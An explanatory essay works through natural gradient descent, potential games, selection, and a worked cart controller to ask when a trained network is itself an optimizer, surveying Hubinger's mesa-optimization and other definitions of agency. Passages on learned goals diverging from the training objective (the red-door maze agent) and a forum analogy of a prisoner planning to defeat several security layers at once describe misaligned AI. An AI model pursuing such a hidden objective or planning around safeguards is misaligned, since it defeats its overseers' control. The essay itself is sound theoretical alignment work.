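Natural gradient descent moves the parameters along −M⁻¹∇L instead of −∇L. The metric M is a symmetric matrix that is positive definite, meaning that vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v. If M is the identity, this is plain gradient descent. For any such M, small enough steps lower L wherever the gradient isn't zero. Shoji and colleagues prove the converse, that any small enough update g that lowers L equals −M⁻¹∇L for some positive definite M.

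To construct M, write y for −∇L. In the limit of small steps, g lowers L when yᵀg is positive, which means that g and y are less than 90 degrees apart. Choose vectors uᵢ that together span all the directions perpendicular to g, and set

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

When M multiplies g, the sum contributes nothing because every uᵢ is perpendicular to g, and the first term gives y. So Mg = y, which rearranges to g = −M⁻¹∇L. For any vector v, vᵀMv is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if v is perpendicular to y and to every uᵢ. Any v perpendicular to every uᵢ is a multiple of g, and g is not perpendicular to y, so v must be zero. M is therefore positive definite.

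With two parameters, let y = (−1, 0) and g = (−1, 1). The vector u = (1, 1) is perpendicular to g and gives the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Using u = (2, 2) instead gives the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Both matrices turn g into y. Shoji and colleagues prove that every valid M has this form. Because the uᵢ can have any length, infinitely many matrices are valid whenever there are two or more parameters.

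In each case one needs g and ∇L before one can write down M. A learning rule that never uses L can therefore satisfy the theorem. Suppose a program runs gradient flow on

K = ½(a − 1)² + ½b²

from the starting point (3, 4), while someone else keeps track of L = ½(a² + b²). The parameters move in a straight line to (1, 0), and L falls all the way from 12.5 to 0.5. Every update before the end is natural gradient descent on L. Yet the program was following K, and it stops at (1, 0) even though L has its minimum at (0, 0). The matrix M hides this by growing without limit as the parameters approach (1, 0), because Mg must still equal −∇L while g shrinks to nothing.

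Shoji and colleagues use the example of feedback alignment, a learning rule that some neuroscientists consider more plausible for brains than backpropagation, the standard method. Backpropagation computes ∇L by passing the output errors backward through the network's own weights, while feedback alignment passes them through fixed random weights. Shoji and colleagues used feedback alignment to train a small linear network to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The loss rose on some steps, but its average fell, and they calculated the matrices M that relate these updates to the ones from backpropagation. For this they needed the true gradient, which feedback alignment never computes in full. They did the same calculation for a stable linear system like the spiral above, which learns nothing.

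*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* had already shown how to write a system with a Lyapunov function V as a matrix times ∇V, provided that V has no degenerate critical points. One of its examples is an oscillator with friction. Shoji and colleagues extend the result to discrete steps, random updates and losses that don't fall at every step.

The extensions have conditions. For steps of ordinary size, the update still equals a positive definite matrix times a vector, but that vector depends on both ends of the step and need not be the gradient of any loss. If the loss goes up and down, Shoji and colleagues replace it with its average over a stretch of future training, which falls whenever the loss at the end of the stretch is lower than at the start. But this average depends on the parameters' future path, so it already includes the learning rule,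 like the integral in the converse theorem. It is still a conjecture that every sequence of updates with an overall improvement can be written in natural-gradient form.

The authors conclude that their findings support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. If "fundamental" refers to the mechanism, the theorem doesn't show this, as the program that followed K illustrates. A more informative result is their measure of how much M has to distort space. If ψ is the angle between g and −∇L, then for the least distorting M, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is

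(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

This ratio is 1 for plain gradient descent, about 5.8 at 45 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. It differs between learning rules, but all of them can be written in natural-gradient form.

### Does gradient descent aim at a small gradient?

A post on an AI alignment forum proposed that gradient descent's true objective is to minimize the total size of the gradient, not the loss, because its steps are proportional to the gradient and it stops wherever the gradient is zero, including at saddle points and poor local minima. The author later acknowledged that this form of the objective was wrong.

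A short calculation shows one problem. Under gradient flow, half the squared size of the gradient changes at the rate

d/dt ½‖∇L‖² = −∇LᵀH∇L

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. If the loss surface curves upward along the gradient, the right-hand side is negative and the gradient shrinks. If the surface curves downward there, the gradient grows.

Suppose the loss is L = cos w and gradient flow starts at w = 0.1, near the maximum at w = 0. The flow obeys dw/dt = sin w, so w increases toward π. It reaches π/2 after about three units of time, when the loss has fallen from 0.995 to 0 but ½‖∇L‖² has risen from 0.005 to 0.5. After that, both fall. A process that descended ½‖∇L‖² would instead move from w = 0.1 back to w = 0, where the gradient is zero and the loss is at its maximum.

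Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, H is positive definite, so the loss and the size of the gradient fall together. We can't tell from training runs in such valleys which of the two the process aims to reduce. On the hill, only the loss falls, but a process may still aim to reduce a quantity that sometimes rises. At the edge of stability, for instance, the loss repeatedly rises even though the program computes every step from the gradient of the loss.

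### Quantities that no participant pursues

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each wants a low cost for themselves.

| Player 1, player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cooperate, defect | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| defect, cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| defect, defect | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

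The last column is a potential, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1996. When only one player changes their choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. In this table, the potential is 2 minus the number of defectors. The lecture slides *Potential Games* give the same game with payoffs instead of costs, and use the number of defectors as the potential.

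Suppose both players start by cooperating. Player 1 defects, which lowers its own cost by 1, and the potential drops from 2 to 1. Player 2 then defects, which also lowers its own cost by 1, and the potential drops to 0. Each player's cost is now 2, up from 1 when both cooperated. The potential fell at every move while the total cost rose from 2 to 4, and neither player was trying to change either quantity.

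Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, another set of lecture slides, describes the incentives in such games as though the players shared a single payoff function, even if their interests conflict considerably. His examples include the prisoner's dilemma and competition between firms that choose how much to produce. This description is accurate as long as players move one at a time, since two players who cared only about lowering the potential would make the same moves. But if offered an enforceable contract under which both cooperate, selfish players would sign it, because it lowers each one's cost from 2 to 1, while players who wanted a low potential would refuse, because it raises the potential from 0 to 2.

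### Selection and fitness

Natural selection supplies another quantity that rises without anyone pursuing it. Consider a population of several types that reproduce without mutation. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and has a fixed fitness fᵢ, its growth rate. Write f̄ for the mean fitness. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The mean fitness then changes at the rate

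df̄/dt = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σᵢ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

which is the variance in fitness, so it can't be negative. In a population split evenly between bacteria with growth rates 1 and 2, the mean is 1.5 and rises at a rate of 0.25. The bacteria merely divide at their own rates. None of them responds to the mean.

The calculation depends on fitnesses staying fixed. Suppose instead that three types play rock-paper-scissors, and each type's fitness is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it. One individual's gain is another's loss, so the mean fitness is always zero. If the shares are unequal, the variance in fitness is positive and the shares cycle forever, with rock becoming common, then paper, then scissors.

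Mean fitness can even fall, as it does when individuals meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma above, with fitness equal to 3 minus the cost. If defectors make up a share x of the population, a cooperator has fitness 2 − 2x and a defector 3 − 2x. Defectors always have an advantage of 1, so they spread. Mean fitness is 2 − x, which drops from nearly 2 to nearly 1 as they take over. It falls at the rate x(1 − x), which is the variance in fitness and the rate at which mean fitness would rise if the fitnesses were fixed.

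Biologists and philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether individual organisms maximize fitness. The biologist Alan Grafen's formal Darwinism project looks for mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimization problem in which each organism acts to maximize its own fitness. The spread of defectors is no objection to this, because each defector does better than it would by cooperating. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, argues that biologists can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. Some genes violate this condition because they spread by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even though they harm the animal.

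The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations instead of maximizing fitness. A taste for sugar helped people survive when sweet food was mostly fruit. The taste persists where sweets are cheap and damage people's health, which is hard to explain if people are pursuing fitness itself. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides consider different environments. Grafen's mathematics describes behavior under the conditions in which selection acts, where an organism that carries out good adaptations may behave just as a fitness maximizer would. Once conditions change, the two descriptions predict different behavior, and the sugar example supports Tooby and Cosmides.

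Hubinger and colleagues, among others in AI alignment, compare training to evolution, with fitness as the selection criterion and humans as the product. The analogy supports the point that a selection criterion can shape something without becoming its goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens in neural networks. It is also imperfect, because nobody specified fitness as a target for evolution, and natural selection does not compute the gradient of fitness.

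### What a chosen loss explains

This difference supports a good reply to the argument so far. A designer chose the training loss, the training program computes its gradient, and each update depends on that gradient. One can therefore infer that training aims at low L from how the program works, without relying on the shape of the loss curve.

In the one-parameter network from earlier, training lowers both the loss L = ½(θ − 3)² and the distance |θ − 3|. If the correct answer in the training set is changed from 3 to 5, the loss becomes ½(θ − 5)² and training takes θ toward 5. Anyone who knows how the program uses L could predict this in advance, but the earlier fall in |θ − 3| gives no basis for predicting it. In the new run, |θ − 3| falls until θ passes 3 and then rises, and one would have to look at that run to find a function that falls throughout.

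L and L² both fall along the original run, so either can serve as a record of it, but replacing L with L² in the program changes the steps it takes. The first step of the original run took θ from 0 to 1.5. The gradient of L² at θ = 0 is −27, so with the same learning rate, gradient descent on L² takes θ to 13.5, and L rises from 4.5 to about 55.

L alone doesn't explain the path of training because, as Surace and colleagues point out, a cost function determines a unique flow only when combined with a metric. A training program uses the Euclidean metric on its parameters, or whatever Adam or a similar method puts in its place, and the path also depends on the starting point, the step size and the choice of batches. L has a weaker role in feedback alignment, where the program computes its updates from the output errors without following ∇L. Changing the correct answers would still change those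 updates.

All of this evidence comes from the training program. A trained network doesn't compute the gradient of L when it runs, and if some quantity falls during the run, usually no line of code refers to that quantity. To find out whether the network would act to keep the quantity low, one has to change the network's circumstances, as opening the window did for the heater and the coffee.

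## A worked example: a controller trained by gradient descent

A cart on a straight track is simple enough to work out by hand both what training lowers and what falls at run time. The example is invented. Let x be the cart's distance from a mark and let u be the distance a controller moves it in one step, so the next position is

x′ = x + u

The controller reads x and sets u = −kx. Its only parameter is the gain, k. The cost of each step is x² + u², so it increases with both the distance from the mark and the size of the move. Engineers call a control problem with linear motion and quadratic costs a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR.

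With k fixed, x′ = (1 − k)x, so a cart that starts at x = 1 is at (1 − k)ᵗ after t steps. If k is between 0 and 2, the cart approaches the mark, and the costs form a geometric series with the sum

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

For any other k the cart never settles at the mark, and the total cost is infinite. J is the training loss, and it depends on k alone. Its slope is

J′(k) = 2(k² + k − 1) / (2k − k²)²

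which is zero at k = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, where J ≈ 1.618.

The second number is the golden ratio and the first is its inverse. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) reaches the same values for the same system by working backward from a deadline. With one step left, the best gain is 0, because a move can no longer reduce any later cost. With six steps left, the best gain is 55/89 and the remaining cost is (144/89)x², leaving out the factor of ½ in the paper's formula. These ratios of Fibonacci numbers already match 0.618 and 1.618 to three decimals.

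### Training the gain

Gradient descent starts at k = 0.2 with a step size of 0.02. The slope there is −11.73, so the first step adds 0.235 to k.

| Training step | k | J(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 2.889 |
| 1 | 0.435 | 1.748 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 1.701 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 1.674 |
| 10 | 0.574 | 1.624 |
| 50 | 0.618 | 1.618 |

The first step lowers the loss even though the curvature at k = 0.2 is about 126, above the threshold 2/η = 100. The curvature drops quickly as k grows, and Litman's weighted average along the step is only about 59. With a step size of 0.2, however, the first step would take k to 2.55. The cart would then overshoot the mark by more each time, and the cost would be infinite. (The formula for J gives −5.4 there, because it no longer equals the sum of the series.)

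The starting gain and the step size also matter in larger problems. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) study systems with many state variables, where the gain is a matrix K. They prove that gradient descent on K converges to the best controller if the first controller has finite cost, the step size is small enough and the starting states vary in every direction. Convergence is not obvious, because with three or more state variables two controllers can both have finite cost while the average of their gains has infinite cost. The proof relies on gradient dominance, meaning the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the squared gradient, so the gradient can't be small where the loss is far above its minimum. They prove a similar result for a program that estimates the gradient from simulated runs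 with slightly altered gains, without access to the equations of motion.

For the cart, the squared slope is at least 9.9 times the excess loss, J − 1.618, at every k between 0 and 2. Under gradient flow, the excess loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−9.9t). *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (Sontag, 2025) derives the formula for J by discretizing a continuous-time problem whose loss is (1 + k²)/2k. Gradient dominance fails in the continuous-time problem because, as k grows, the slope levels off at ½ while the loss keeps growing. Gradient flow from a large k therefore lowers the loss at a roughly constant rate of ¼ until k gets close to its best value.

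Sontag uses the loss as a Lyapunov function to analyze training with errors in the gradient. The convergence proof in *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control* (2026), which covers a different controller, uses the gap between the loss and its minimum as the Lyapunov function.

### Running the cart

If training stops and the cart runs with k fixed, J(k) is constant, at 2.889 for the untrained controller and 1.618 for the trained one. The table shows both controllers starting from x = 1.

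| Step | x, with k = 0.2 | J(k)x² | x, with k = 0.618 | J(k)x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.889 | 1 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.849 | 0.382 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.183 | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.757 | 0.056 | 0.005 |

The distance |x| falls in both runs, and so does x². J(k)x² is the cost-to-go, the total future cost from the current position if the same controller keeps running. (Starting from x instead of 1 multiplies every cost by x².) It falls at each step by the cost of that step:

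J(k)x² − J(k)x′² = (1 + k²)x²

With k = 0.2, for example, the cost-to-go drops by 1.04 on the first step, 1 for the distance plus 0.04 for the move. The drop is positive everywhere except at the mark, so the cost-to-go is a strict Lyapunov function for the running cart. This function resembles the integral behind Massera's theorem, with the cost of each step in place of the squared distance.

The same argument works with many state variables. Fazel and colleagues write the cost-to-go as xᵀP_K x, where the matrix P_K satisfies

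P_K = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP_K(A − BK)

A and B describe the motion, and Q and R set the costs. The first two terms give the cost of one step, and the last term gives the cost-to-go after that step.

The decreases in |x|, x² and the cost-to-go therefore don't depend on training. They occur even with k = 1.9, which sends the cart back and forth across the mark and has a loss of about 24. An observer who sees these quantities fall can conclude only that k is between 0 and 2.

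People confuse training the controller with running it, perhaps partly because both lower the expression J(k)x². Training changes k while x stays at its starting value of 1, whereas running changes x while k stays fixed.

A stricter test does separate the two controllers. Suppose the controller could choose any move now but had to return to its usual rule afterward. The cheapest choice would minimize u² + J(k)(x + u)², which gives

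u = −[J/(1 + J)]x

For the untrained controller the formula gives a gain of 0.743, so its actual gain of 0.2 isn't the best choice even by its own cost-to-go. For the trained controller the formula gives 0.618, which is its actual gain. (Repeatedly replacing the gain with the one from this formula, a method called policy iteration, takes k from 0.2 to 0.743, then 0.624, then 0.618, in far fewer steps than gradient descent needs here.) The trained controller passes the test, but it doesn't make any such comparison when it runs and only multiplies x by −0.618.

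### Which cost is the controller minimizing?

The result of this test depends on the cost one uses. If effort has a weight r, so that each step costs x² + ru², the total from x = 1 is (1 + rk²)/(2k − k²). Its slope is zero when rk² + k − 1 = 0, or

r = (1 − k)/k²

Every k between 0 and 1 is exactly optimal for the r given by this formula. The untrained controller, with k = 0.2, is optimal for r = 20. With that r, its cost-to-go is 5x² and the best gain is 5/(20 + 5) = 0.2, so the controller passes the test it failed with r = 1. Over the first three training steps, r falls from 20 to 2.99, 2.44 and 2.10, and it ends at 1.

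Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective a system's behavior appears to optimize. One could say that the cart's controller had a behavioral objective before training began, and that training reduced that objective's weight on effort from 20 to 1. This description predicts every move on the original track, but the controller does not store r, so an observer has to calculate it from k and the equation of motion.

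The description still has some content, because it doesn't fit every controller. A gain between 1 and 2 brings the cart to the mark but would need a negative r, which rewards effort. If any cost function is allowed, the description fits every controller of this form, including those that send the cart away from the mark. Each is optimal for the cost (u + kx)², which is zero whenever u = −kx.

Control theorists have long looked for costs that make a given controller optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, looked for the criteria that lead to a given optimal policy and solved some simple cases. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control law is optimal and for which costs, a question now known as the inverse problem of optimal control. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) credits him with the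 linear quadratic version and suggests that engineers could use a recovered cost to build similar controllers for other applications.

Work on the problem continues in papers such as *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025). *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) examines whether a set of optimal trajectories fits only one cost matrix. For the cart, k determines r uniquely, but only because we restrict the cost to the form x² + ru². Uniqueness within a chosen family of costs doesn't show that the controller contains any of them.

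### A sensor that reads too high

Suppose that after training, the cart's position sensor slips and reads x + 0.5. The trained controller then sets u = −0.618(x + 0.5). The cart starts exactly on the mark.

| Step | True x | True x² | Sensor reading | Reading squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.095 | 0.191 | 0.036 |
| 2 | −0.427 | 0.182 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| 3 | −0.472 | 0.223 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

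The controller drives the cart off the mark and toward −0.5. The squared reading falls at every step while the true x² rises. J(0.618) stays at 1.618 because J gives the total cost for a cart with an accurate sensor. The actual total cost is infinite, since the cart settles at −0.5, where each further step adds 0.25.

A short test could miss the fault. If the cart starts at x = 1, the first step takes it to x = 0.073, and x² drops from 1 to 0.005. x² begins to rise toward 0.25 only on the next step.

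Training didn't cause the failure either. With the faulty sensor, the untrained controller moves the cart from 0 to −0.1, then to −0.18, and eventually toward the same point as the trained controller. Any gain between 0 and 2 leads there, so training changed only how fast the cart approaches it. Retraining k with the faulty sensor wouldn't correct the error, because the controller would need a second parameter, a constant added to u, to cancel the offset.

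A stronger motor can make the trained controller raise the sensor reading, which counts against the conclusion that it was aiming at a low reading all along. The table does favor that aim over keeping the cart near the mark, and training could not separate the two because the reading and the position were then the same number. But suppose that the sensor works and someone installs a motor that moves the cart four times as far, so that x′ = x + 4u. The trained controller now multiplies x by 1 − 4 × 0.618 ≈ −1.47 at each step. The cart crosses the mark every time and ends up farther away, and the reading grows along with the distance.

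If the controller computed its gain by minimizing the total of x² + u² and had an accurate model of the new motor, it would reduce the gain to 0.236. Instead, it keeps multiplying the reading by −0.618. This is evidence against the idea that it pursues a low reading in any sense that extends beyond the original cart. Fazel and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns the system used in training, so it doesn't guarantee that the controller will work with the new motor. Fazel and colleagues list robustness as an open problem for methods that learn without a model of the system.

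### From one parameter to many

Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, study a system with a single state variable and a controller that adds the output of a neural network to that of a fixed gain. The network has no constant terms and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. However many units it has, the controller reduces to two gains, one for when the state is positive and one for when it is negative. They prove that with suitable initial weights, enough units and a small enough step size, gradient descent very probably keeps the controller stable at every step and brings its cost down to the optimum.

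The extra parameters do affect the path of training, because two controllers that behave identically can respond differently to the next training step. Suppose the cart's k is a product ab of two weights. Starting with a = 1 and b = 0.2 gives k = 0.2, and so does starting with a and b both equal to 0.447. The two controllers move the cart identically at first, but after one gradient step with η = 0.02, the first has k = 0.455 and the second has k = 0.305. Sontag reports that in the continuous-time version of this problem, the cost falls faster when the weights in the two layers start out more unequal.

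Even with these extra weights, the controller is far simpler than a large neural network. It doesn't search through possible moves, and no part of it represents the mark or the cost. Yet training lowered its loss, and at run time it lowers its cost-to-go and is exactly optimal for the cost used in training. The same three facts about a large network would therefore not be enough to show that it searches or represents a goal. A large network might do both, and the cart gives no evidence about how often training produces networks that do.

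## What makes a trained network an optimizer rather than only something optimized

Training optimized the cart's controller by adjusting its gain until the total cost was as low as possible. Researchers define "optimizer" in several ways, and the finished controller is itself an optimizer under some of these definitions but not others.

The definition that AI alignment researchers cite most often comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. In their terms, every AI system has a purpose, which is what someone optimized it to do. Only optimizers also have a goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for.

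Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as their standard example of something that was optimized but isn't an optimizer. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm and compares no options. Its designer was the optimizer, because they searched for an object that would do the job. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally like the cap, since training optimized them for low error but they don't perform optimization themselves. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings for a low loss. A planning program that compares plans is also an optimizer.

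### Two controllers that make the same moves

This definition depends on a system's internal structure, so it can classify two systems differently even if they behave identically. The trained controller from the previous example multiplies the cart's distance x by −0.618. Suppose another controller considers 4,001 evenly spaced moves u between −2 and 2, calculates

u² + w(x + u)²

for each, and makes the move with the lowest result. The weight w is its only parameter. With w = 0.25, it moves the cart like the untrained gain of 0.2, and training can raise w to 1.618, where it moves the cart like the gain of 0.618. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the controller that searches is an optimizer and the one that multiplies is not.

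*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*. The criterion the network uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*, and the criterion by which training selected the network is the *base objective*. For the searching controller, the base objective is the total cost J, which depends on w. The mesa-objective is the formula above, which the controller uses to compare moves u while w stays fixed. The two are different functions on different sets of options, even when they lead to the same moves. The multiplying controller has the same base objective but no mesa-objective.

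Both controllers also have a *behavioral objective*, the one their behavior appears to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues define this more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, much as inverse optimal control infers a cost function.

The three objectives can differ. If every door in training is red, for example, a maze agent that searches for paths to red objects would do perfectly. The base objective would favor doors and the mesa-objective would favor red objects, but an observer couldn't tell which of these the agent's behavior served until it met a blue door.

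Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a brick arguably has a behavioral objective. One can always give a score of 1 to whatever an object does and 0 to anything else. The cost function (u + kx)² did the same for the cart. Such an objective is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing the behavior. Hubinger and colleagues expect optimizers to have more informative behavioral objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

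Hubinger and colleagues took the bottle cap from Daniel Filan's post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits the example to Abram Demski. Filan was criticizing definitions by which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that standard, the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. Some of these definitions would exclude the cap because it is easy to describe as a rigid object, so Filan adds a more complicated example, his liver. He could not earn money without it, but it would be wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance.

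In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that such definitions also leave out real optimizers. Suppose a second chess program would take over if the first one failed. The first program searches for a good move at every turn, but removing it would not change the results. Filan wants a definition that someone could check by reading a program's code, and in a later review of his bottle cap post he wrote that he did not know of one.

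### People and learned rules

If an optimizer must search according to an explicit objective, humans may not qualify. Matthew Barnett raises this objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, pointing out that most human optimization is implicit, although humans are supposed to be the prototypical mesa-optimizers. He suggests in the comments that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, and so rely mostly on learned rules of thumb.

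Barnett also describes a small network that moves toward a key when one is in view and otherwise follows the wall. The network only applies this rule and then chooses the highest number in its output layer, though someone watching it might think that it compares plans by how many keys each would collect. The final choice shows that the search definition is vague. If choosing the highest of a few numbers were enough, any image classifier that reports its highest-scoring label would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues clearly don't intend this, but they don't specify how much search is enough.

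A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* replies that a little search can matter a great deal. The commenter compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob plans his escape for one hour a day, and Carol never plans one but would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 96% of the day, but he is much closer to Alice as a security risk. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five open. Bob can look for a plan that defeats all five at once, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give his chance of escape.

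This is a good answer to the claim that humans fall outside the definition entirely, since people do sometimes compare plans, for instance to get out of debt. It doesn't help with Barnett's network, which never compares plans. One of Hubinger's co-authors says in the same discussion that he would give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He would keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it, whatever the right account of goals is.

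If a network explicitly represents its objective, researchers might find it with a tool for reading the network's internals. Barnett warns that looking for an objective this way would be much harder, and perhaps the wrong approach, in a network that runs on learned rules.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't mention search or a represented objective. A closed building site with its workers is an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the workers put up a new one in the morning.

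Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back to √2. The basin of √2 doesn't include every number, although Flint treats every number as a possible starting point. If the estimate is changed to −1, the program ends at −√2, and if it is changed to 25, the estimates grow without limit.

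The bottle cap fails Flint's test because the states with the water inside are both its target states and its entire basin, and water that escapes does not return. Flint also excludes a feed-forward network (one that passes its input through the layers once) that identifies faces. He includes a tree, although no part of it is the optimizer, and a ball in a valley, although he considers it a weak case. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would make the system more robust, because it could lift the ball over a barrier that gravity could not get it past. The robot is also easier to *retarget*, because changing a few bits of its memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, while no tiny change to the valley would do this.

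The cart and its controller also form an optimizing system, since the cart returns to the mark after a push. It does so at any gain between 0 and 2, so they were already an optimizing system before training began.

Flint says that optimizing systems are dynamical systems with attractors, which brings his definition close to ordinary stability. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature is therefore a weak optimizing system. Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, accepts this consequence in *Defining optimization*, counting simple attractors as optimizers and describing agents as a more interesting class. This position is consistent, but calling a trained network an optimizer in this sense doesn't distinguish it from the coffee.

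Flint's definition has the opposite problem, since it can exclude programs that search once and stop. Suppose a route planner compares a thousand routes, keeps the shortest so far in memory, and prints it at the end. If someone overwrites the stored length with zero halfway through, no later route can beat it, and the program prints whichever route it had stored by then. Flint notes that most computer code can't recover from such changes. Yet the planner is clearly an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. If the system also included a driver who asks for a new route after every wrong turn, it would tend to reach the destination. But then whether there is an optimizer would depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

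### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice counts. Gradient descent selects parameters this way. A control process, such as Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. We can judge a selection process by comparing its choice with a random option from the same set, but to judge the missile we have to imagine paths it didn't take.

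Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski points out that a guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target and still steer by a fixed formula, so by their definition it would have no goal. Among simpler systems, he says a thermostat has meaningful sensors and actuators, while a bottle cap has neither. A typical chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, but it uses selection when it searches through many moves before making each one. Demski thinks systems simpler than this already start to look like agents.

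A controller that searches well can still control the cart badly. With the stronger motor, the searching controller still finds the best of its 4,001 moves according to its formula, but the formula assumes the old motor, so the cart keeps overshooting the mark, as it did under the multiplying controller. Replacing x + u in the formula with x + 4u lets the same search bring the cart to the mark, whereas the multiplying controller has no such model to correct.

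Zachary Kenton and co-workers made this kind of adaptation their criterion for agency in 2023. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) summarizes the criterion as saying that agents would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. The multiplying controller would change its gain only if someone retrained it for the new motor, so whether it meets the criterion depends on whether one counts the training program as part of the system.

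Demski doesn't precisely define selection or control. He suggests that they may be two ways of analyzing the same system, and he ends by saying he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Several researchers have turned his idea into a calculation.

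Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's response to each input. An agent description gives a goal, from which one works out the best actions, allowing for some mistakes. Starting with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent descriptions, and M_d is the same average over the device descriptions.

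They apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid with four colored balloons, each of which could be its goal. Suppose all four balloons stand in a row at one end of a corridor. If the triangle takes ten steps straight toward them, their basic formulas give a probability of 0.96 that it is an agent. If it takes ten steps straight away from them, the probability is about 0.0004. But a machine that always moves straight ahead could produce either result, depending on which way it faced at the start. To find out whether the triangle is such a machine, one would have to turn it around.

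Orseau and colleagues also discuss a thermostat, which one can describe about equally briefly as a device that heats when the room is too cold or as an agent that keeps the room at a set temperature. Another of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This network can play well even without the tree search that the full program uses to look ahead. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of weights, but describing it as an agent that wants to win at go takes only a few words. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider it natural to describe the network in terms of goals, even though it only reacts to positions. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is not an optimizer unless its layers carry out a search of their own.

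MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimizes a utility function U. For a single decision, they model a system of competence β as one that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βU). They take the β that predicts best and subtract the score of a random guess:

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/n)

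Here π_β(action) is the model's probability for the action taken, n is the number of possible actions, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese, and its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because the same utility function U predicts its behavior equally well with a negative β. A system that can't affect U scores zero.

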